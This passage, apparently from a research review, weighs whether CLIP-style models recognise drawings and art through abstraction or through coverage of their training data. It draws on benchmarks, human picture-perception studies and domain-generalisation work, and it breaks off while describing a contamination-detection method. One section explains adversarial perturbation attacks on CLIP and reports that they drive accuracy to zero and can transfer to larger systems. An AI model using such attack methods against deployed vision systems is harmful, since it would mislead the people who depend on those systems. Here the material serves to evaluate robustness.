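This is a problem for a pure coverage account. The best model is right more than half the time on photographs rebuilt from vertical strokes, slightly more often than the best person. A model that could recognise objects only in styles it had trained on should be near chance. People did best relative to the models on mosaics and glitches, the two distortions with obvious counterparts online. That seems to be the opposite of what coverage predicts, which is that models should do best, relative to people, on the distortions that most resemble things on the web.

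The fine-tuning result shows that familiarity still matters a great deal. Li and colleagues took a large CLIP model trained on about two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 new photographs with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The average across all six rose from about 57% to 88%. The paper gives inconsistent starting scores for geometric shapes and stickers, but its figures for the other four distortions are consistent.

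So the model had about two thirds of the accuracy it could reach with direct training on these distortions. The experiment was meant to show that the images still contain enough information to identify the objects, and they do. But the tuned model may have used features that no person would, such as regularities in how the distortion affects the background of boat photographs.

### What the models may be using

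High accuracy on LAION-C doesn't always mean that a model has recognised an object. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object and the geometric shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues think that models often rely on the small parts of the background that remain visible. For example, a model could answer "boat" because it sees a patch of sea, without having any concept of a boat. The models beat people by wider margins on these two distortions than on any other except the checkerboard.

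The researchers also compared which images people and models got wrong, using a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share one would expect by chance given their accuracies. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, they should agree by chance on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of images. If they actually agree on 70%, then $\kappa = 0.18/0.48$, or about 0.38. In the experiment, $\kappa$ between models and people ranged up to about 0.4, similar to the values for older models. The models had become as accurate as people without becoming much more like them.

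A model's training method may explain some of its success on covered images. EVA scored 53.4% on stickers, more than twice the score of the large LAION-trained CLIP. Li and colleagues suggest that the EVA models benefited from being trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If so, a photograph full of stickers is less novel for EVA than it first appears, even though LAION has nothing like it.

Training on the web doesn't seem to be necessary for a good score on LAION-C either. A medium-sized network trained only on a larger version of ImageNet, with labels instead of captions, scored 47.1%. A network of about the same size that was first trained on LAION scored 36.4%, although the two were equally accurate on ImageNet's ordinary photographs. The LAION-trained network also cut images into larger squares, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap.

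Still, it suggests that coping with distorted photographs is a different ability from recognising art, where LAION-trained models are far ahead of ImageNet-trained ones. That makes it harder to use LAION-C as evidence for either explanation. If CLIP succeeded on sketches because of a general ability to ignore appearance, we would expect it to be ahead on vertical lines too, but the LAION-trained network scored 35.2% on that distortion and the ImageNet-trained one 42.8%.

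### Why distorted photographs are not art

LAION-C consists of altered photographs, so the objects keep their true proportions, their natural surroundings and usually some of their colour. At the mildest intensity, the changes can leave most of the texture intact. Before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, the large CLIP model scored 89.0% on the mildest mosaics but only 14.7% on the most severe.

A computer also applies a distortion by a fixed rule, whatever the picture shows, while an artist's decisions depend on the subject. Someone drawing a lion may enlarge the mane, reduce the body to a single curve, and leave out the legs and the savannah. To recognise that drawing, a model needs to have learned which features identify a lion and how people tend to exaggerate them. With a lion behind a checkerboard, it needs to discount the changes in brightness and use the photographic detail that is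 left.

The vertical lines come closest to art, since they replace fine texture with strokes that follow the edges of the image, although the strokes take their colours from the original photograph, unlike those in a pencil sketch. A general ability to recognise objects regardless of style should therefore help most here. The best model's 58.2% is well above chance, but people outperformed every model at the highest intensity.

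LAION-C therefore refutes the claim that web-trained models can recognise objects only if they have seen them depicted in the same way. It provides much less evidence about whether they could recognise a drawing in a new style. The failure on quick drawings shows that a model can cope with one large change in appearance and fail completely on another.

### The same content in different styles

Another approach is to redraw the same kind of picture in many styles and measure how much accuracy falls. Chae, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this with simple geometry diagrams in *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models*. They asked questions that adults find trivial, such as whether two lines are parallel. They drew one set of diagrams in a plain textbook style. They drew another set the same way, then passed it through an image generator that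 kept the edges in place but changed the colours, textures and materials to match a written description.

| Model | Plain diagrams | Restyled diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 43% |
| o3 | 62% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 64% |

All 11 models scored 6 to 12 points lower on the restyled diagrams. The researchers solved 1,080 problems from the two sets and got 99% right, so the restyling rarely made a problem unsolvable. For these models, $D$ is probably not far below the full drop.

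This is reasonable evidence that the models hadn't fully separated what a diagram shows from how it looks. It is weaker evidence about art, because the questions are about angles and lines, and someone can recognise a dog without judging any angle precisely. The restyled set also used different diagrams and left out questions about colour, which the restyling often made unclear, so the different mix of questions may explain part of the drop.

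The styles were not new either, because an image generator produces styles it has learned from its training data and needs a written description of each one. Any style that people can name and a generator can produce is likely to be fairly common online. The drop therefore shows that a change of style can hurt performance even when the style is probably familiar, perhaps because geometry diagrams in that style are unfamiliar. The strict coverage explanation predicts this, and so does imperfect recombination.

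### A more decisive test

A better test would have people use an invented style to draw objects that models already recognise. For example, artists might have to build every object from interlocking hooks, with larger hooks for the nearer parts and no outlines. They should draw from memory, since tracing photographs would preserve the proportions and poses that make distorted photographs easy to recognise. They should also leave out the background, so that a model can't identify a boat by the sea around it.

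Each artist would also draw the same objects in ordinary pencil. This provides the familiar-style scores that $D$ requires and controls for how well each artist draws each object. Four artists drawing 60 objects would produce 240 drawings per style, enough to measure a model's accuracy with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The objects should include both commonly drawn ones, such as dogs, and rarely drawn ones, such as radiators. A model that relies on having seen drawings of the same object should do particularly badly on the radiators.

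One group of people should select the drawings and another should provide the human scores. If researchers kept only the drawings that people recognised and then reported the same people's accuracy on them, they would overestimate human accuracy. Since people adapt quickly, only their first few attempts at each style should count. Participants should choose from the same list of names as the model.

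Researchers should test models trained on a dataset they can search, such as LAION. An artist might reinvent an existing style without knowing it, so the researchers should search for the training images most similar to each new drawing. They should measure similarity with a network other than the one they are testing, and inspect the closest matches themselves. They should keep the drawings offline until the testing is over, because published drawings can end up in the next model's training data.

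The test needs at least two kinds of model, one trained only on photographs and one trained on an equal number of images that include art. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs, so this part of the test would take very little work. If both models kept their accuracy when the style changed, that would strongly support the abstraction explanation. If only the art-trained model did, it would suggest that the model had learned from existing art how to ignore style. If neither did and people still recognised the drawings easily, coverage would be the better explanation.

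Even if a model succeeded on one new style, supporters of a looser version of the coverage explanation could argue that the hooks resemble, say, embroidery. Researchers could address this by testing five or six invented styles, some close to existing art and others very remote from it. They could then plot accuracy against each style's distance from the nearest training images, after adjusting for how hard people found the style. Accuracy should fall steeply with distance if the coverage explanation is right, and stay nearly flat if the abstraction explanation is right.

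Finally, a test must distinguish failing to see an object from failing to name it, since the manuscript results show that these can be very different. A simple classifier on top of each image network, trained only on labelled photographs of the 60 objects, would do this. If the classifier recognised the hook-built dogs but the zero-shot model did not, the problem would be in the naming.

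## How people recognise pictures without having seen many

The invented-style test described above, like most tests of abstraction, uses people as the standard. But most adults in these tests have seen a great many pictures, often with a caption or a parent's explanation. Their skill with sketches, like CLIP's, could come from having seen similar pictures. To find out whether people need that exposure to recognise pictures, researchers have to test people who have seen few of them.

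### A child raised with almost no pictures

In *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (1962), Hochberg and Brooks studied a boy whose parents kept pictures away from him until he was 19 months old. He learned words only from toys and other solid objects. With one exception, the toys had no pictures on them, and nobody named a picture when he could hear.

His parents couldn't keep every picture from him. He often passed a Japanese print at home and many billboards on the highway. Six times he came across a picture book or glimpsed a baby food label. His spinning top had elves on it, and his high chair had a decal of babies.

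At 19 months he began to look for pictures himself. He saw a horse on a television in the next room and cried "dog", and he pointed to the decal and said "baby". His parents could hardly keep ignoring these remarks, so the researchers began the test.

They showed him 21 cards, one at a time, with outline drawings and photographs of familiar things such as a car, a shoe, a doll and keys. With one exception, he saw the drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he couldn't reuse an answer he had given for the photograph. Two judges who had not been present learned his pronunciation from recordings of him naming the real objects. They then listened separately to the test recordings and tried to identify what each card showed from eight possible words.

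Both judges identified enough of the line drawings that the probability of doing so by chance was well under 1 in 100. The boy did make mistakes, such as giving one card his sister's name, apparently because she had just walked in. The judges may also have misheard him, as one "shoe" was possibly a "thank you" for the card.

He then spent a month with picture books, without anyone naming the pictures for him, and took a second test with new cards. Two cards showed a wire box he had recently played with. He immediately called one drawing "box" but was unsure about the other, which Hochberg and Brooks would not have expected from an adult.

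They concluded only that at least one child could recognise pictures without instruction. Testing one child with a small vocabulary can't show how common or how broad the ability is, and he had seen some pictures. In CLIP's terms, his training data contained a little art but no captions for it. Networks can learn from images without captions, so he may have learned something about how pictures look from the billboards.

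Even so, the strict coverage explanation doesn't fit him well. It would require him to have seen outline drawings of shoes and keys, and to have learned what they were without anyone telling him. More likely, he connected the drawings with the solid objects he had handled.

Studies of younger infants give similar results. Bovet and Vauclair's (2000) review, *Picture recognition in animals and humans*, describes three-month-olds who had never seen a photograph but looked longer at one of their mother than at one of a stranger. One-year-olds could match a real object to an outline drawing after looking at the object for 30 seconds, but not after 15. These experiments mostly measure where infants look, so they show that an infant notices a resemblance, not that it knows what the picture depicts.

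### Adults with little experience of pictures

The evidence from adults is more mixed. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, quotes a missionary in what is now Malawi who found that people could not see an ox and a dog in a black-and-white picture. Once a boy had picked out the dog's nose, eyes and ears, the older people saw the dog too. In another account, an audience fled from a projected picture of an elephant. Deregowski considered such anecdotes ambiguous and turned to experiments.

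In one study, adults from remote African villages had to match a picture of an animal to a toy. They rarely chose the wrong toy for an animal such as a lion, but chose at random for a kangaroo. They had little experience with pictures in either case, so the difference probably came from their knowledge of the animals.

A comparison in Nigeria from the 1930s gives more direct evidence about exposure to pictures. Kennedy (1974), in *A Psychology of Picture Perception*, describes how the anthropologist S. F. Nadel showed photographs to Yoruba people, whose culture was rich in carved figures and handmade pictures, and to their neighbours the Nupe, whose art was decorative and depicted nothing. Both groups identified people and animals about equally well, and both easily recognised even a bush fire in a dark, indistinct photograph. They differed in how they interpreted the scenes, such as what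 they thought a person in the photograph intended to do.

Bovet and Vauclair report that members of a remote Ethiopian population recognised drawings only gradually and with considerable effort, and seemed to find the task stressful. They call it an apparent paradox that adults without experience of pictures may struggle when infants seem to manage. Differences between the tests may explain much of this, since infants only have to look longer at one picture than another, while adults have to tell a stranger what the picture shows.

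Adults most often failed to see depth in pictures. William Hudson, a psychologist in South Africa, showed people drawings of a hunter with a spear, an antelope nearby and a small elephant in the distance. Some drawings also showed depth with overlapping hills or a road whose edges converged. Many African participants, including some with schooling, said that the elephant was nearer to the hunter than the antelope was, or that the hunter was aiming at the elephant.

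Deregowski reports two checks on this result. In the first, people built a model of a drawing of two connected squares. Many of those who had missed the depth in Hudson's pictures built a three-dimensional model, so his test was probably too severe. In the second, unskilled African workers moved a spot of light until it seemed as far away as each figure in a picture. They put it at the same distance for the hunter and the elephant, while people who had passed Hudson's test put it further away for the elephant.

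Kennedy criticises Hudson's work on several grounds. Labourers in South Africa, taken from their work and questioned by a white man, had reason to be anxious, and some took as long as an hour to answer. The drawings were also sketchy. Some participants saw spears or a hole in the two lines meant to be a road, which Kennedy thinks was reasonable. His most important observation about recognition is that all of Hudson's groups identified the people and animals fairly consistently, but had trouble with the spatial relations between the objects.

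### Learned convention or ordinary vision

These studies bear on an older dispute about how pictures represent things. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1968 that pictures are a system of symbols, like written language. On this view, a drawing of a dog stands for a dog because of cultural conventions that viewers have to learn. The opposing view is that people recognise things in pictures with the same visual abilities they use to see the world, so a viewer who knows dogs needs little or no instruction.

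If Goodman were right about all pictures, they should have meant as little to the boy as an unfamiliar script. His view also doesn't easily explain how quickly the villagers in Malawi learned. They saw the dog within minutes of someone pointing out its features, and nobody learns to read that quickly. It seems they needed help finding the object but could then recognise it for themselves.

But some pictures depend on convention. Deregowski's example is a stylised bear by Tsimshian artists of the Pacific Northwest. It shows the animal split open, and viewers identify it partly by symbols, so only people who know the code can fully understand it. People may also have to learn which lines represent a road or a distant hill. Both views can therefore be right, but about different pictures or different parts of one picture.

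For the argument about CLIP, this means that human performance supports abstraction only for pictures that ordinary vision can interpret.

### Line drawings as views of a real scene

A line drawing of a ball is a black circle on white paper, and real balls have no black line around them. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, proposes that people nevertheless see such a drawing as if it were a realistic view of a scene under particular lighting. His argument starts with a way to turn a scene into a drawing:

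1. Paint everything in the scene matte white.
2. Remove all the lighting except a single lamp at the viewer's position.
3. Trace the darkest curves in the resulting image with a black pen.

If $\mathbf{p}$ is a point on a surface, $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction the surface faces at that point, with length 1, and $\mathbf{c}$ is the viewer's position, the brightness of the point is

$$I = \frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p})}{\lVert\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p}\rVert}.$$

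Suppose a lamp at the viewer's position lights a white object, and a pen traces the darkest parts of what the viewer sees. Brightness falls from 1 where the surface faces the viewer to 0 where it curves out of sight. A ball is black at the rim, so the pen draws a circle. On a more complicated object, the pen also follows the dark bands along folds and hollows. An earlier study found that methods like this predict most of the lines that artists draw when they copy a three-dimensional shape faithfully.

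Hertzmann suggests that vision interprets the lines in a drawing as shading on a white object lit only from the front, and recovers the shape from them. The viewer need not have seen an object like this. People know matte white things, such as bones and mushrooms, and scenes lit by a single source, such as the full moon or a torch. Because human vision copes easily with new combinations of shape, material and light, experience of the world alone could be enough to understand a drawing. This resembles the recombination account of CLIP, except that all the parts come from real scenes.

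The proposal has had little direct testing. Hertzmann offers an informal demonstration with a network that estimates how far away each part of an image is. The network had trained only on photographs and live-action film, but it gave plausible results for some line drawings, particularly street scenes. It did poorly on many others. A 2023 brain-imaging study, *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, found that information about an object's category emerges about as quickly for drawings as for photographs, which suggests that drawings need no extra processing. That fits the proposal, but practice with pictures might also explain the speed.

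Some lines are also hard to explain with the theory. A drawing of a solid cube usually has lines along the edges between its visible faces, where the lamp would leave no dark curve. Viewers might take these lines for painted marks or thin grooves, or might have to learn what they mean. Hertzmann notes that studies of untrained viewers don't appear to have tested whether they can interpret such lines. These studies include the work of Hochberg and Brooks, a 1975 study by Kennedy and Ross of the Songe of Papua New Guinea, and a 1977 study by Jahoda and colleagues. A drawing of the wire box doesn't test this either, because each line stands for a real piece of wire.

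In *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (2021), Hertzmann predicts that any biological or engineered system that understands real images should also understand line drawings. CLIP models trained only on photographs seem to contradict this, since they did less than half as well on most renditions as models also trained on art. But if understanding an image means recovering its shapes and lighting, models that rely on texture may not understand photographs, in which case the prediction doesn't apply to them.

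### People and networks on sparser drawings

Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, compared people with networks. A professional artist drew 42 objects twice, once as a line drawing that closely followed the contours of a photograph and once as a looser sketch with distorted contours and proportions. Online participants named each picture in one word. The researchers tested VGG-16, an older network design, in three versions: one trained on ImageNet, one trained on photographs with altered textures, and one fine-tuned on about 51,000 drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

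| | Photographs | Line drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, trained on photographs | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, trained on photographs with altered textures | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

Each score comes from only 42 pictures, but the main differences are far too large to be due to chance. After fine-tuning on drawings, the network did almost as well on line drawings as on photographs, but it still failed on most of the sketches. People scored only a few points lower on the sketches, whose distorted shapes don't exactly match any real view. Under Hertzmann's account, such distortions have to be changes to the imagined object, so the account explains the careful drawings more easily than the loose ones.

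Singer and colleagues also examined the layers of the photograph-trained network. The middle layers represented the relations between objects similarly for photographs and line drawings, but this similarity fell sharply in the later layers. The fine-tuning changed only the later layers. Features learned from photographs were therefore good enough for recognising careful drawings once the network had learned from other drawings how to use them, a step the boy managed without any named drawings.

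People too have trouble recognising sparser pictures. For *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object from 5,563 people, who had at most 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each sketch. Other people labelled a sample of the sketches, choosing from 1,854 names. Their average accuracy was 3% for the 4-second sketches and 20% for the 32-second ones. These figures are low partly because answers close in meaning to the right one, as many of the wrong answers were, still counted as errors.

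For each of 17 vision models, the researchers trained a classifier on the sketches, with only the 128 drawn objects as possible answers, so the models' accuracy can't be compared with people's. Instead, they measured whether models and people succeeded on the same kinds of sketch. CLIP was among the models that matched people best, but every model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

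People are an imperfect standard. They were right 73% of the time on an older collection of 20,000 sketches of 250 kinds of object, according to *A Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network for Real-Time Recognition of Hand-Drawn Geometric Shapes* (2026). The average person did worse than the best model on the distorted photographs of LAION-C.

More recent work finds that the gap narrows as training sets grow. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into fragments and removed more and more of them. When 35% of the fragments remained, people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second still chose the right one of 12 categories half the time. Most of the 1,038 models did far worse, even with a classifier fitted to similar fragments. But GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without such training, and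 the size of a model's training set had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy.

In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) tested networks on pictures of 24 subjects, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a minimal picture built from shapes such as triangles and ellipses. For each picture, they ranked all 24 pictures in another format by the network's measure of similarity. The correct match would rank 12.5 on average by chance, and it ranked 2.2 with the best network, DINOv3. The researchers assumed a perfect rank of 1 for people, since people recognise all the drawings immediately. DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion images without captions, so captions aren't necessary for linking photographs with very simple drawings.

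Neither result can separate abstraction from coverage, because a network trained on more images has usually seen more drawings as well.

When models also process language, some of their apparent knowledge of drawings may come from language rather than vision. Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, gave such models a sketch and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked for the order in which someone had drawn them. The answers tended to follow the usual human order. The researchers traced this knowledge to the language model by blanking, withholding or swapping the sketch. In a separate test, the models became less accurate at locating an object's parts as sketches became sparser.

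### The experience that image models lack

The adults in these comparisons had seen pictures all their lives, so their accuracy shows how well a visual system can recognise sketches but not how much exposure to pictures it needs. Together, the findings from the boy, the infants and people such as the Nupe are good evidence that some visual systems can recognise familiar objects in photographs and simple outline drawings with very little experience of pictures. This kind of abstraction is therefore possible, but these findings don't show that CLIP is capable of it.

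The boy's training differed from CLIP's in more than its lack of art. CLIP trained on separate still pictures. By 19 months the boy had probably been awake for about 6,000 hours, and he had watched objects turn, move behind one another and pass from light into shade. He had also felt their shapes in his hands. This would have taught him where a shoe ends and the floor begins, which is what an outline shows.

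This difference limits what the failure of photograph-only models can show. These models may do badly on sketches because networks need to see art, or because still photographs teach too little about shape. To find out, researchers could train a network on video from cameras worn by young children, with every picture, screen and printed label removed, and then test it on outline drawings of objects in the video. If it recognised them, that would show that a network can also learn to recognise drawings without having seen any. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have needed to handle objects, as children do, rather than to see pictures.

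## What success on art says about robustness in general

Researchers have often treated CLIP's scores on art as a sign that it copes with unfamiliar images of every kind. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list six papers from 2021 to 2024 that assume CLIP can generalise to images unlike its training data. Many methods of adapting CLIP to new tasks keep it close to its original state, and Son and colleagues point out that these methods rely on the original model being robust.

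The reasoning has four steps:

1. CLIP recognises most of the objects in a test such as ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.
2. Those images are unlike the ones it trained on.
3. It can therefore recognise objects in images unlike the ones it trained on.
4. It should therefore also cope with other unfamiliar images, such as pictures from a wildlife camera or scans from a new hospital.

If the coverage explanation is right, the claim that these images are unlike CLIP's training data is false, and conclusions based on it are unsupported. CLIP might still be robust, but its scores on art would not be evidence of that.

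If the abstraction explanation is right, a high score shows that CLIP can handle a new style of depiction. Extending that conclusion to wildlife camera images and hospital scans requires the further assumption that the same ability handles other kinds of change. A model could learn to ignore colour and texture and still fail when an animal is half out of the frame.

### Art and wildlife cameras

There is some evidence that a model can be good at art without being good at other unfamiliar images, and the reverse. CLIP models trained only on photographs did badly on art but were as robust as ordinary CLIP models on new collections of photographs. On the distorted photographs of LAION-C, a LAION-trained network did worse than a similar one trained on ImageNet. The photograph-only models may have done badly on art mostly because they were unfamiliar with it, so these results don't show that a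 truly abstract ability would be confined to art.

Teterwak and colleagues provide a clearer example. One of their five collections, Terra Incognita, has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations, each treated as a domain. The table compares it with PACS, the small collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The CLIPood method fine-tunes CLIP, here on every domain except the one tested.

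| Model | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on LAION-400M, zero-shot | 97.0% | 33.2% |
| The same model, fine-tuned with CLIPood | 96.8% | 58.5% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on all domains, including the one tested | 97.2% | 92.4% |

CLIP was almost perfect on PACS, which is mostly art, but wrong about two thirds of the time on animal photographs from wildlife cameras. The animals are harder to tell apart than the objects in PACS, since the choices include coyotes, dogs and bobcats. But the model trained on pictures from the same cameras got 92.4% right, so the pictures usually contain enough information to identify the animal. That figure may be a little too high, because one camera can take many nearly identical pictures. Even so, anyone who used CLIP's accuracy on PACS to predict its accuracy on the wildlife photographs would have badly overestimated it.

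### Very small changes to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that someone has calculated to make a model give the wrong answer. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $L$ is the model's error and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The usual attack works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, moves every value slightly in that direction, undoes any change beyond the limit, and repeats.

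In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked several CLIP models on 1,000 random images from each of 13 test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The "robust" models had extra training that taught the image network to give an altered image nearly the same embedding as the original. Their text networks had similar training against altered text.

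| Model | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R, attacked | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-Sketch, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large | 86.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Robust version | 83.3% | 55.5% | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| LAION-trained CLIP, larger | 88.4% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust version | 85.7% | 58.3% | 52.9% | 31.0% |

The ordinary models got none of the attacked images right. Robust training raised the accuracy of OpenAI's model on attacked renditions from 0.0% to 55.5% and slightly lowered it on unaltered ones. Two models with nearly the same score on art can therefore differ by more than 50 points on attacked images, so a high score on art is almost no evidence of resistance to attack.

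This doesn't count against abstraction in particular. The ordinary CLIP models also scored 0.0% on most of the attacked photographs, although they had undoubtedly trained on many photographs. A network could have a single concept of a dog that covers every style, and a deliberate change to the picture could still disrupt how it computes that concept. An attack is also a harsher test than an unfamiliar picture, because the attacker searches for the worst possible change. The attacker usually needs access to the network, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that attacks developed on CLIP can also work on larger systems that use it.

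*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness. Ordinary CLIP averaged 2.69% accuracy under attack across 15 datasets, while the paper's best robust version averaged 43.85%. The paper also found that the protection can be narrow. Models that earlier defences had trained against attacks on specific classes, such as "kit fox", did poorly when the attack aimed to move an image out of a broader class, such as "canine".

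### Deciding what is unfamiliar to a model

A better test of robustness needs images that are unfamiliar to the model, which are hard to find when the model has trained on much of the web. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that using a pretrained model also means using its entire pretraining dataset. It also calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory, because researchers who repeatedly test on a new domain are already using that domain.

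One response is to limit what the model learns before the experiment begins. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), Yu, Zhang and colleagues examined the standard practice of starting from a network trained on ImageNet's labels. They compared training only the last layer with fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning should do better if the useful knowledge comes from the experiment's own training domains, but training the last layer may be enough if that knowledge comes from ImageNet.

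On PACS photographs, training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy and fine-tuning gave 97.4%, so the network had already learned nearly everything it needed from ImageNet. On PACS sketches, the figures were 45.9% and 77.1%. Of the two, only the sketches were a fair test of what the network could learn from the other domains. For a network pretrained on web data, sketches may be as poor a test as the photographs were for this one.

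Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or pretraining on images without labels. They also recommend testing each model on several domains, which makes it harder to tune the model to one of them. With one label-free starting point, the ranking of ten methods changed. RSC rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth.

Removing labels works reasonably well for ImageNet, which contains hardly any art. It would not solve the problem for web data, because the drawings would still be among the training images. Fang and colleagues found that a network trained on web images without text kept most of the robustness of a CLIP model trained on the same images. Training from scratch avoids the problem, but most of the usual collections are too small for it.

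Teterwak and colleagues keep the pretrained model and instead divide the test images by how closely CLIP matched each one to its correct label before fine-tuning. They count images with a similarity between 0.21 and 0.4 as well aligned, and those between 0.15 and 0.21 as poorly aligned. They discard images below 0.15, where many labels are wrong, and images above 0.4, where the picture often contains the object's written name.

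Averaged over the five collections, CLIPood scored 84.7% on well-aligned images and 57.1% on poorly aligned ones. Some of that gap is there because poorly aligned images are harder for any model. On DomainNet, CLIPood trailed a model trained on the tested domain by 2.7 points on well-aligned images and by 14.9 points on poorly aligned ones. Fine-tuning on other domains therefore closed much less of the gap where CLIP had learned little to begin with. Averaging over all images hides this, especially in a domain such as DomainNet's clip art, where most images are well aligned.

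### Distance from ImageNet

Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on a wider range of images, using 33 datasets that included sketches, handwritten digits, satellite images and microscope slides of possible tumours. They scored each dataset by its distance from ImageNet, averaging one measure for the images and one for the class names. For the class names, they added ImageNet's classes to the list of possible answers and measured how much probability the model still gave to the dataset's own classes.

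Results after fine-tuning tended to be worse on datasets further from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.756. The paper describes this as a correlation with accuracy, but its plot shows the change from zero-shot accuracy. On the most distant datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole network made CLIP less accurate.

The study is weak evidence about how CLIP handles styles it has never seen. The correlation was −0.608 for the class-name measure but only −0.099 for the image measure alone, so the result depends much more on which things the model has to name than on how the pictures look. The scores also measure distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's web data, and a dataset of sketches can be far from ImageNet but close to the web data. The study is still good evidence that fine-tuning on ImageNet doesn't help equally everywhere.

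### Ordinary objects in unusual photographs

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for unfamiliar cases in ordinary photographs of homes, streets and traffic. They use two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each photograph matches the name of an object in it. An object counts as out-of-distribution for a model if its name scores low or another name scores higher. It goes into the hard group if it is out-of-distribution for both models, and into the easier group if it is for only one. The test has two questions about each object, whether the photograph contains it and whether it does not, so always answering "yes" gets 50%.

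| Model | Ordinary cases | Easier group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |

The models in the study are no longer current, so newer ones may do much better. The drop is still striking because the objects are common and the pictures are all photographs. Evidently, a model can have trouble recognising even a familiar object in a photograph if the object is in the background or has an unusual form.

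It is less clear that these cases are unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues chose them because two models matched them poorly, but this also selects objects that are small or partly hidden, which are hard to see however many similar photographs a model has trained on. Asking Gemini to work through the question step by step raised its accuracy on the hard group from 63.54% to 73.45%, so some of its errors did not occur because it was completely unable to recognise the object. OODBench is better evidence that high average scores hide weak spots than that unfamiliarity causes those weak spots.

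### The practical case for coverage

Someone who only wants a reliable product may reasonably ask why any of this matters. If the model will work on images like those on the web, training on a great many of them is a sound way to make it reliable. Suppose a share $p_d$ of the images it meets comes from domain $d$, and its accuracy on that domain is $a_d$. Its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_d p_d\, a_d,$$

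and the reason for each $a_d$ makes no difference to the total. A service that sorts pictures from social media will receive cartoons of dogs much like those in its training data. Its users have no reason to care whether it learned to recognise them by abstraction.

Developers can also fix a weakness by extending the training data to cover it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues greatly improved a photograph-only model's accuracy on renditions by replacing some of its training photographs with renditions. On Terra Incognita, training on pictures from the tested cameras raised accuracy by more than 30 points over the best-known alternative in the table above. Yu and colleagues, who want stricter tests, agree that people who care mainly about performance should use the strongest pretrained model they can get.

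The argument depends on knowing what the model will encounter. Wildlife cameras take photographs, but training on web images evidently doesn't prepare a model for them. In medicine, as Yu and colleagues point out, cost and privacy make it hard to collect enough varied data. A developer can't fill such gaps by collecting more web images, and may not discover them until the model is in use.

Averages can also hide failures that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 90% of the time on the 99% of images that resemble its training data and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 89.2%, barely below the 90% it would have if it did equally well on every image. The failures hardly matter in a photo album, but for a car's cameras, the remaining 1% might include most of the situations in which recognising an object prevents an accident.

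The argument also does not apply when someone chooses images to defeat the model. An attacker can draw nearly all the model's images from the domain where it is weakest, so its accuracy on the usual mixture does not predict its accuracy under attack.

### Models whose training data is secret

Researchers can search LAION for sketches. For most current commercial models, however, nobody outside the company can count the art in the training data, look for copies of a test, or retrain the model without those copies. These models may also have been trained on test material at several stages, because developers usually train an image network and a language model first and then train the combined system on selected questions and pictures.

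Without access to the training data, we can't infer from a model's failure on a test case that such cases were unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues checked the training data of open models and found very little overlap with their kind of test case. For closed models they rely on accuracy, arguing that these models' scores drop by about as much as those of the open ones. But a closed model could have trained on many such cases and still do badly on them. Similarly, a high score on sketches could reflect either abstraction or training on sketches.

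Contamination detection can recover part of the missing information. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, developed a method that needs only a model's answers. It changes each test item in four steps:

1. Pick a different option as the new correct answer. For a photograph of a speed limit sign, the answer might change from 35 to 45.
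2. Have a language model describe a picture that fits the new answer.
3. Have an image generator redraw the original from that description, keeping its main outlines.
4. Discard any result that people can't answer unambiguously.

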